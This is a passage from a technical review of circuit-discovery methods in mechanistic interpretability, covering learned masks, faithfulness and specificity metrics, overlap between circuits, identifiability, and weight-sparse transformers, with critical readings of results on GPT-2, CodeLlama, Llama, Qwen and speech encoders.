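Training raises the θ of heads whose joint removal does the most damage. The number of heads removed together shrinks during training, from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 on GPT-2 small. Large sets often contain both a primary head and its backup, so their joint effect is visible, and the smaller sets that follow separate the heads. Because of Adam's rescaling, the final values of θ don't show the size of each head's effect. The ranking instead adds up each head's gradients over the run, after normalising them and limiting extreme values.

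Sampling sets and pinning witnesses are two ways to expose the same interactions, but sampling sets helped more in practice. Shrinking the sets improved every score on all three models tested, compared with training on single heads throughout. Pinning all the eligible witnesses lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B it improved one score and lowered two. The default settings for all three models pin no witnesses, so pinning does not explain any advantage those settings show below.

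### Necessity and specificity

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use two scores for the effect of ablating the circuit. The first, which they call kill, measures necessity. It is the drop in the logit difference when the top ℓ heads carry altered values, divided by the drop when all the heads do. The second, called net, measures how specific this damage is to the task:

net = min(1, kill) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill on that task).

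Suppose patching a circuit removes 0.8 of the behaviour on IOI, removes 0.3 and 0.1 on two other tasks, and improves performance on a third other task. The improvement counts as zero damage, so the average collateral damage is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or 0.13, and the net score is 0.8 − 0.13, or 0.67. Without this subtraction, a set of heads that every task needs would score highly as a circuit for each of them.

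The circuit recognition score (CRS) combines circuit sizes by capping each value at 1 and averaging on a logarithmic scale. It can rank faithfulness curves differently from CPR. On subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one curve stayed at zero until about 1% of the heads and then overshot the model, while another rose from the smallest sizes on. CPR was higher for the late curve (1.01 to 0.94), and CRS was higher for the early one (0.76 to 0.59). Because of the cap, CRS, like compactness, ignores overshooting instead of penalising it.

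### The two methods compared

The main experiments test each of three models on five tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, addition, repeated word sequences, and tracking which object is in which box. This table gives the average CRS, with one JuntaLearner setting per model.

| Ranking of heads | Faithfulness | Necessity | Specificity | Worst specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
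| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

JuntaLearner and MAttr score about the same on faithfulness, with MAttr ahead in eight of the fifteen cases. JuntaLearner is ahead on necessity in twelve cases and on specificity in thirteen. A negative specificity means that removing the circuit damaged the other tasks more than its own task. The pattern follows from how the methods are trained, since MAttr ablates everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner ablates the circuit itself, as a necessity test does.

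The second row fits poorly with the argument about self-repair. Patching heads one at a time ignores interactions completely, yet it scores almost the same as JuntaLearner on every average. Choosing JuntaLearner's settings separately for each task and score widens the gap, to 0.54 against 0.47 on specificity, but selecting the best of many runs favours JuntaLearner because patching has no settings to choose. On Qwen3-1.7B, the settings with the best specificity pinned witnesses on all five tasks, so witnesses may account for part of this gain. On these tasks, interactions between heads seem to change the ranking less than the IOI example suggests. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it trained in 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching took 97. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

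Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the two methods on the benchmark's public test set, using MAttr's released rankings of whole components rather than the edge version that scored 5.6.

| Measure | Ahead on the 12 benchmark pairs |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness, by CPR | MAttr, mostly through overshooting |
| Faithfulness, by CMD | JuntaLearner |
| Faithfulness, by CRS | MAttr |
| Necessity, by CRS | JuntaLearner |
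| Specificity, by CRS | JuntaLearner |

The largest difference is in CMD, which averages about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr when calculated from the published totals. A ranking that recovered nothing until it included every component would score 0.75. MAttr's circuits overshoot so much that, by this measure, they are further from the model than that ranking's circuits. Yet MAttr also scores better on CRS, which doesn't reward overshooting, so it does recover the behaviour with fewer components. Its objective could be changed to match the model's output instead of exceeding it, as in Edge Pruning, while keeping the random budget and the single ranking.

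The benchmark results for necessity and specificity are less reliable than those for faithfulness. They come from one training run per pair and, on some of the multiple-choice tasks, from as few as 17 prompts. They also cover only the attention heads in each ranking. In GPT-2, patching the first MLP block alone destroys the behaviour on every task, so any IOI ranking that put this block first would get the maximum score for necessity and zero for specificity.

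## What learned masks have shown about particular models

Most experiments so far have tested the masks themselves, often on tasks that researchers already understood fairly well. Other studies have used learned masks to find out something new about a model. The largest of these tested whether a model does a task the same way when the prompt changes.

### Instructions and worked examples in CodeLlama-13B

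A user can give a language model a task by writing an instruction or by showing it a few solved examples. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to test whether CodeLlama-13B relies on the same mechanism in both cases. The model had to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". One type of prompt told the model to evaluate the expression, and the other showed three solved expressions first.

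They trained one mask for each type of prompt. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or 1,120 GPU-hours, nearly 1,500 times as many as a run on GPT-2 small. The target sparsity was 120%, which is impossible to reach, so the size of each circuit depends partly on when training stopped, as it did with the impossible targets on GPT-2 small. The table shows each circuit's accuracy on both types of prompt and how often it gave the same answer as the full model.

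| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Same answer as model, instruction | Same answer as model, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Example circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

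Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the model's edges but is nearly as accurate as the model on its own type of prompt. This similar accuracy overstates how closely the circuits imitate the model. The instruction circuit is only 2.75 points less accurate, but its answer differs from the model's on 10% of prompts. All the percentages in the table are multiples of 0.25, which suggests that they come from 400 prompts instead of the full test set of 3,070. If so, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about two points, and the smallest differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

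On instruction prompts, the example circuit scored only 3.5 points below the instruction circuit, but on example prompts, the instruction circuit scored 12.75 points below the example circuit. The examples may therefore engage something that the instruction circuit lacks. But the example circuit is 41% larger, which could explain part of the difference.

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that one mechanism, represented by the 653 shared edges, explains much of the performance in both settings, and that each setting also needs additional components. Consistent with this, the shared edges alone are less accurate than either full circuit is on its own prompts.

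### How much overlap should one expect?

If the two circuits were random sets of edges, the expected number of shared edges would be

1,041 × 1,464 / 3,872,820 = 0.39.

The actual overlap is about 1,660 times as large as random edges would give. Bhaskar and colleagues' figure of "over 1,700" is slightly too high. A bigger problem is that random edges are too easy a comparison. If the edges of every circuit in this model were drawn from the same 0.1% of the graph, two circuits of these sizes would share about 393 edges even if their tasks were unrelated.

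A stricter baseline would shuffle the circuit while keeping its general shape. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which trains node masks on an image-recognition transformer, does this by permuting each mask within each type of location, which preserves the number of active nodes at each type. For CodeLlama, one could shuffle the kept edges among all edges that join the same pair of layers.

Circuits for unrelated tasks would be an even better comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured overlap between tasks for circuits based on attribution scores, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. In the Gemma-2 models, circuits of whole components overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 for any two tasks under EAP-IG, and the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. Circuits of single neurons overlapped by at most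 0.19, except on two closely related sets of science questions. How much two tasks seem to share therefore depends heavily on the size of the parts. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) also distinguishes overlap between groups of connections from overlap between individual weights.

The two CodeLlama circuits have a Jaccard overlap of 653/1,852, or 0.35. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds per task, pairs of circuits for the same task mostly overlapped by 0.5 to 0.7. So training selects noticeably different edges even when the model, task and prompts are the same. The CodeLlama study trained only one mask per type of prompt, so its results don't show how many of the 1,199 unshared edges are due to the prompt and how many are due to the random seed.

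The cross-evaluation also needs a circuit from an unrelated task. If an IOI circuit in CodeLlama also scored 70% on Boolean expressions, the 72.50% from the shared edges would be weak evidence of a common mechanism. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) runs each task's circuit on every other task, and also reports the scores with all edges original and with all edges altered. It finds its circuits with EAP-IG, but the same design would work with trained masks. An earlier study of whether language skills share mechanisms, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), also used EAP-IG, because it estimates an effect for every edge, and left masks to future work.

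Good performance on both types of prompt doesn't prove there is a single mechanism either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on mixtures of two tasks and found that one circuit could remain faithful to both. Between 88% and 99% of its edges also belonged to at least one of the circuits found for the tasks separately. Such a circuit may combine two separate mechanisms, and the 653 shared edges could also contain several mechanisms.

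### Two heads that may evaluate an expression

Cross-evaluation and overlap don't show how CodeLlama finds the answer. To study this, Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small, densely connected region of the example circuit, because they considered the full circuits too large to interpret. In an expression "a or b", head 16 in layer 8 attends from "or" to the previous token, "a". Head 24 in layer 10 attends from "b" to "or", where it reads the first head's output. The first head could therefore bring the value of "a" to the operator, and the second could combine it with "b".

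The same attention pattern appears when "a" is a longer expression in brackets, with the first head attending to the closing bracket. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the model might estimate the value of the bracketed part, continue with the next operation, and check the estimate later, which would let it process both steps in parallel. They present this as a hypothesis because an attention pattern shows which positions a head attends to but not what information it takes from them.

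A patching experiment could test the first part of the hypothesis. In "True or False", replacing the first head's output at "or" with its output from "False or False" should change the answer from True to False. In "True and False", the corresponding replacement from "False and False" should not change the answer, which is False either way. If the heads only responded to the positions of the operators, neither replacement should change the answer.

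*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) looks for small circuits, which are easier to study, in transformers with few nonzero weights. It trains masks on nodes instead of edges. At every level of task loss, the resulting circuits were much smaller than those found with gradient attribution. But the settings were hard to choose, and the search for them took 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, in 32 rounds of eight.

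### Separate mechanisms for successive predictions

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* used masks in a case where other experiments could check the answer. It trained small transformers to predict sequences of five-number vectors. Within each sequence, a fixed orthogonal matrix turns each vector into the next. The model sees parts of several sequences, each introduced by a label. When one of the labels appears again, the model must continue the matching sequence from where it stopped.

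For the first prediction, only the label indicates which sequence to continue. Once the first vector has appeared, the model can also identify the sequence by checking which of the earlier ones would have produced that vector. The study therefore examined whether the model uses different mechanisms for these two predictions.

It trained a separate edge mask for each, with a modified version of Edge Pruning that minimises the squared error of the prediction instead of the KL divergence. The errors below are for the circuits after rounding. Always predicting a vector of zeros would give an error of about 1.

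| Circuit | Edges | Error, first prediction | Error, second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| First-prediction circuit | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Second-prediction circuit | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Each circuit does well on its own prediction and much worse on the other, and the two share no edges. Each needs at least one edge into the output, so the two predictions must reach the output through different components, at least in these circuits. The circuits are less separate than the lack of shared edges suggests, because the second-prediction circuit has an error of 0.32 on the first prediction, far lower than the error from guessing zeros.

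The published total of 32,936 edges doesn't match the model that the study describes, which has 12 layers of 8 heads. If the token and position embeddings count as separate sources, that model has 15,656 edges, while one with 12 heads per layer has exactly 32,936. The masks came from an earlier training run, whose model may have had a different shape. Two random circuits of these sizes would share an average of 0.24 edges with the published total, or about 0.5 with the smaller one, so they too would most likely have no edges in common. The lack of shared edges is evidence of separate mechanisms only if two masks trained for the same prediction would overlap, which the study did not test. The study also used only one arrangement of five sequences for pruning, and recommends more arrangements and separate training and test data for future work.

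The experiments without masks are more convincing. When the final label pointed to the wrong sequence, the fully trained model got the first prediction wrong, but its later predictions hardly changed. In another experiment, all the sequences passed through the same vector at the point where one of them resumed, so only the label identified the sequence. With two sequences, the error on the second prediction rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1. The model therefore uses the label for the first prediction but mostly relies on the preceding vector for the second.

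The label still has some effect on later predictions. Late in training, when the label had not yet appeared in the prompt, the model partly treated the continuation as a new sequence. The second prediction also improved well before the first during training. A similar gap in timing appeared in the training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model, on Spanish-to-English translation with arbitrary labels, although the study trained no masks on that model.

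### Small circuits in speech encoders

Wei and colleagues applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two transformers that turn recorded speech into vectors, to test whether these models also contain small circuits for particular tasks. A speech encoder doesn't predict words by itself, so they added a one-layer classifier and trained masks on the encoder's weights and edges.

The six tasks were recognising vowels, consonants, whether a consonant is voiced, spoken keywords, the speaker's emotion, and fake recordings. For Wav2Vec 2.0, the masks kept 1.2–3.9% of the weights and 0.3–1.6% of the edges. The table gives the HuBERT results, with accuracy on test recordings. The "random" column gives the results for masks that Wei and colleagues trained on a network with random weights.

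| Task | Full encoder | Masked encoder | Masked random network | Weights kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicing | 94.1% | 96.9% | 86.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Vowels | 79.8% | 89.2% | 77.3% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Consonants | 78.2% | 79.4% | 57.4% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Keywords | 97.8% | 91.4% | 79.7% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Emotion | 63.4% | 63.5% | 58.4% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Fake recordings | 95.0% | 96.0% | 89.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

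The masked encoder often does better than the full one, which is a problem if the circuit is meant to explain the full encoder. On vowels, masking raised Wav2Vec 2.0 from 55.3% to 85.6%, so its circuit does something that the full encoder and classifier did not. Even a masked random network reached 74.3%, which means the mask had learned much of the task by itself, as Cao and colleagues' masks did on random language models. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training may work somewhat like fine-tuning.

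The paper argues that the advantage over random networks shows that the masks use computation the encoder learned in its original training. The evidence is strong for consonants, where HuBERT's lead is 22 points, and weak for emotion, where it is 5. In detecting fake recordings, the random version of Wav2Vec 2.0 scored 89.0% and the trained one 88.7%. If about nine in ten recordings are fake, calling all of them fake would score about as well.

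Wei and colleagues also replaced the trained classifier with a fixed random one, and the masked encoder still reached 88.0% on vowels with HuBERT. They take this as evidence that the computation happens in the encoder, not the classifier. But the random classifier's weights are arbitrary, so the mask must have changed the encoder's output to fit them.

### Which layers the speech circuits read

The edge masks also removed most queries' and keys' connections to much earlier layers, which suggested that attention heads rarely need those layers' outputs. This alone is weak evidence, because the masks remove nearly all edges. In one late layer where every source was available, Wei and colleagues also saw no clear pattern in which sources the keys could lose. They therefore repeated the edge search with these long-range connections cut in advance, so that the affected inputs could read only the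 current and previous layers.

| Encoder and task | Nothing cut | Queries and keys cut | Values cut too | MLP inputs cut too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, vowels | 89.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 42.2% |
| HuBERT, consonants | 79.4% | 75.1% | 71.3% | 8.3% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, vowels | 85.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 53.9% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, consonants | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.6% | 35.7% |

Attention heads, unlike MLP blocks, can mostly do without direct access to distant layers, although HuBERT loses eight points on consonants when its heads lose that access. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to heads mainly routing information while MLP blocks store it. Another possibility is that the MLP blocks pass early information along. A head that reads only the previous layer can still receive this information if the MLP block there can read earlier layers. Cutting the MLP inputs removes this indirect route.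 Patching early outputs into selected MLP blocks could help distinguish the two explanations.

### Combining 39 phoneme circuits

*CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) tested whether circuits can be combined, as should be possible if they are separate working parts. It used 39 HuBERT circuits, each of which detects a single vowel or consonant. Keeping every weight and edge that belonged to either of two vowel circuits worked much worse than running the circuits separately. Some circuits were several times denser than others and dominated the combination, and parts that one circuit needed could harm another.

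Their solution goes through the network one matrix at a time and lets circuits share a combined mask only if none of them loses more than 0.02 in F1 score. It merges circuits into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, keeping any sharing that worked at an earlier stage. On the 15 vowels, the merged circuits reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for separate ones. To transcribe a syllable, another circuit detects whether the vowel or the consonant comes first, and the merged circuits then identify the two sounds. This system transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% without merging.

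For 99.5% of the matrices, at least some phonemes shared a combined mask, but all of them did for only 30.3%. A shared mask contains the parts of all the circuits involved, so sharing may only mean that each circuit still works when the others' parts are present. It doesn't show that HuBERT uses the same parts for different sounds. The method also rescales the masks by factors between 0.05 and 5, which can change the strength of the original computation. Wei and colleagues have shown that the circuits can work together in a modified network, which is useful for engineering but doesn't describe how the original HuBERT works.

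### What a mask can establish by itself

Claims about where information flows need the least additional evidence, because running the rounded circuit directly tests whether the remaining connections suffice. In the speech encoders, this test showed that attention can work without most long-range connections, but not that the intact encoder normally works without them.

Testing whether two behaviours share machinery requires at least one mask for each. It also requires repeated runs to measure how much masks for the same behaviour vary, circuits for unrelated behaviours to measure the usual overlap, and cross-evaluation to check whether the shared parts contribute to both behaviours. The cross-evaluation results for CodeLlama are promising, but the repeated runs and the comparison with unrelated behaviours are missing.

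None of these masks alone showed what a model computes. In the recall study, the evidence came from changing the labels and vectors and predicting the model's response. Bhaskar and colleagues used a mask to find two heads among CodeLlama's 1,600, but nobody has yet tested what those heads do.

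## Whether a small set of edges explains a behaviour

People who call a circuit an explanation usually mean that it is small, reproduces the behaviour, and computes something a person can describe. A circuit can have one of these properties without the others. The full model reproduces its own behaviour perfectly, but nobody can follow it, and the smallest circuits from Edge Pruning fit on a page but often give the wrong answer. Each property therefore needs its own evidence, and so does the assumption that the model works the way the circuit does.

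### Small in which units?

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so a circuit of 98.8% sparsity keeps about 390 of them. The two circuits small enough for Bhaskar and colleagues to draw on a page are about a fifth of this size. The Greater-Than circuit, with about 75 edges, ranks the hundred possible year endings in roughly the same order as the full model, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but it gives correct years only 0.44 more probability than incorrect ones. The pronoun circuit, with about 68 edges, gives the right pronoun on 55% of prompts and matches the full model's answer on 64%. The circuit typically makes the right pronoun about 2.6 times as likely as the wrong one, so either the margin varies widely between prompts or some other word is often the most likely.

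Specifying which 390 of the 32,491 edges a circuit keeps takes only about 3,000 bits, or less than 400 bytes, but the list doesn't describe what happens inside the nodes. In GPT-2 small, one attention head has about 197,000 weights and one MLP block has about 4.7 million. When Haider and colleagues reran Edge Pruning, its circuits kept all 12 MLP blocks on every task, which left more than 56 million MLP weights unexplained.

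Smaller nodes leave less to explain inside each one, but the size of the circuit depends on which kind of small unit the researcher picks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They selected units by attribution scores, without training a mask, and set the rest to their mean values. Circuits made of hidden MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP blocks' output vectors.

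The likely reason is that each neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes training more likely to give individual neurons distinct roles. The output vector is a linear mixture of all the neurons, so one active neuron can change thousands of output coordinates. A circuit of one neuron may therefore become a circuit of thousands of coordinates, even though the network does the same thing.

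The scoring method also affected circuit size. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues closed this gap by switching to RelP, an attribution method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers during the backward pass. About 200 neurons then recovered nearly all of the behaviour, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. This count includes only MLP neurons, not the attention heads that bring information about the subject to the verb. It cannot be compared with Edge Pruning's 390 edges, which join whole heads and blocks.

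### The test affects the faithfulness score

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers run the test as well as on the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every such test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
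- whether to destroy a signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

They then rescored the hand-found IOI circuit. The original study had mean-ablated the nodes outside the circuit, separately at each token position, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

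| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | much higher |
| Use values from random altered prompts instead of means | lower, though clearly so only for nodes |
| Ignore token positions when deciding what to ablate | lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing the averages | much higher |

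Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one. The original study had described its circuit as edges at particular token positions, and the test closest to this description gave a median well above 100%.

The last row of the table depends on the order of dividing and averaging. Suppose the model favours the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 0.5 on another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and by 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Prompts on which the model's lead is tiny can dominate the second calculation, and Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the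 model on average but not on many individual prompts.

KL divergence is never negative, so when it is averaged over prompts, overshooting on one prompt cannot cancel undershooting on another. But the average can still be low when the circuit fails badly on a few prompts.

Miller and colleagues also explain why altered prompts did so badly on the compiled programs that Conmy and colleagues tested. In the xproportion program, the edge from the input to the attention head supplies only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge's value can be replaced with one from another prompt without affecting the result, and the edge is unnecessary under that ablation. Zero ablation removes the positions, which makes the edge necessary. Conmy and colleagues searched with altered prompts but compared the results with the edges that zero ablation requires. When Miller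 and colleagues used the same ablation for both, ACDC, a gradient method and an edge-based version of subnetwork probing all recovered both programs perfectly.

One program therefore has two correct circuits, and the choice of ablation determines which one a search should find. The same is true of IOI, where zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation suits one who wants only the choice between names. Two IOI circuits with different edges may both be correct, because they may explain different tasks.

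### How many circuits fit equally well?

Different circuits can also pass the same test. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks, with sparsity targets of 97.5% for IOI, 99% for Greater-Than and 97% for pronouns. The circuits for each task had nearly the same size and KL divergence, but their edges differed. Across the 66 pairs of circuits for each task, the overlap (shared edges divided by edges in either circuit) was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7.

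At 97.5% sparsity, a circuit keeps 812 edges. If two such circuits share s edges and overlap by 0.6, then

s / (1,624 − s) = 0.6, so s = 609.

The two circuits share 609 of their 812 edges. Two random sets of that size would share only about 20, so the masks are far from arbitrary. But a researcher who studied one circuit would spend a quarter of the effort on the 203 edges that the other, equally faithful circuit lacks.

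Pairwise overlap also doesn't show how many edges appear in every run. In one extreme case, the same 609 edges appear in every circuit and the other 203 are new each time. In another, every run draws its edges from the same pool of 1,083, including each with probability 0.75. Two circuits then share about 609 edges on average, but only about 34 edges appear in all 12. The published overlaps fit both cases. Counting how often each edge recurs would distinguish them and give researchers a better list of edges to study than any single run.

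Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital while others are redundant. Some of the disagreement may also have less interesting causes, since Edge Pruning can keep edges that have no effect, and a gate close to the rounding threshold may round up or down.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual criteria could pick out a single explanation even in principle. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Of its subnetworks, 85 always gave the right answer on their own.

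They also counted the ways to interpret each circuit, treating every neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if activations of 1 and 2 both count as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Both readings fit the activations, and the choice affects which readings are possible for later neurons. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

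Another approach is to propose an algorithm first, then look for neurons that respond to interventions in the same way as its variables. This did not produce a unique explanation either. With just two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network then has less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones also had many valid circuits, with 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

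These numbers probably overstate the problem for edge masks. The networks were tiny, and a circuit only had to give the right answers. Masks trained with KL divergence must also match the model's probabilities, and their sparsity penalty rules out many larger circuits. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler circuits still left more than one explanation in their networks. They also question rejecting a completely different explanation because it has one extra node.

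They also argue that an explanation may not need to be unique. If a researcher wants to predict or control a model, any circuit that allows this is good enough. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different quantities but make identical predictions. This defence works for someone who uses a mask as a tool, but not for someone who claims to have found the mechanism by which the model does a task.

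### Does the model work the way the circuit does?

Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by removing one edge at a time. For each edge e in a circuit C of a model M, they compared

m(e) = D( M ‖ M without e ) and c(e) = D( M ‖ C without e ),

where D is the KL divergence. If the circuit works like the model, edges that matter to one should matter to the other. They tested one circuit for each of their four GPT-2 tasks, with between about 400 and 1,160 edges. The two quantities rose together almost linearly, and every edge in the circuit that was important to the model was also important to the circuit. Some edges mattered slightly to the circuit but not at all to the model. This could happen if the full model repairs itself through backup routes that the mask has removed.

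The result is encouraging, but the test covers only edges that the mask kept, so it would miss a removed edge that the model needs. Removing edges one at a time also can't reveal two edges that substitute for each other. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend checking any insight from a circuit on the full model. They also warn that a circuit whose outputs match the model's perfectly can still misrepresent how the model computes them, a problem researchers call an interpretability illusion.

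Such an illusion may arise when the model handles a set of prompts in more than one way. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao deliberately created this situation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by combining addition prompts with entity-binding prompts, which list the object in each of several boxes and ask what one box contains. They used EAP-IG to find circuits that each kept 5% of the edges. The table shows each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model.

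| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits for addition and entity binding fail on each other's prompts, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the search on both tasks together returns one circuit that does well on both. About the edges in this mixed circuit, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

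A single task can also involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or kind of content. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. In 43 pairs both circuits transferred without a clear loss, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question concerned the eighth object. If only one circuit transfers, the mechanisms are not necessarily separate, because one circuit may contain the other.

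The overlap between circuits did not reliably predict whether they would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. A moderate overlap is therefore weak evidence that two circuits work the same way.

These experiments used attribution scores, but the same problem could affect trained masks, because their loss is also an average over all the prompts. With a strict sparsity target, a mask might keep the edges that serve the most common kind of prompt and drop the rest. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts with similar attribution scores before searching for a circuit in each group. This works with any search method, so researchers could train one mask per group. The groups are only hypotheses about different mechanisms, and researchers still have to test these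 hypotheses with cross-evaluation.

### What further tests can rule out

Defenders of circuits can cite more than a single faithfulness score. Edge Pruning's masks worked on held-out prompts, so they cannot have succeeded by memorising the training prompts. Tests on other tasks can show that a circuit is specific. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, which makes it unlikely that any 5% of the edges would suffice. The CodeLlama-13B circuits offer some evidence of generality, since each worked fairly well on the other's type of prompt. Necessity tests can show that the rest of the model cannot easily replace the circuit, as with the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement.

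A circuit that passes all these tests is unlikely to be an accident of the search. But it may still consist of hundreds of edges between components that nobody understands, so passing doesn't show that a person can say what the circuit computes. One way to make circuits easier to understand is to change the model before searching for them.

### Models trained to be sparse

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, takes this approach. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

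Their circuits consist of much smaller parts than Edge Pruning's. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, they give each node a trainable number τ between −1 and 1, keep the node if τ is positive, and minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept),

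where c is the price of a node. The forward pass uses gates of exactly 0 or 1, and the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid, as in straight-through estimation. Removed nodes take their mean activation over the model's general training data. Gao and colleagues gate nodes because this takes less computation, but they say that gating edges directly would be ideal.

After training, they keep just enough nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right answer. Because the circuits are often over- or underconfident, they also fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's output logits. They are unsure whether this correction is justified in general.

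On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues then studied three of the circuits by hand. The simplest selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string, and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

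Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all tokens so far. A second head then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

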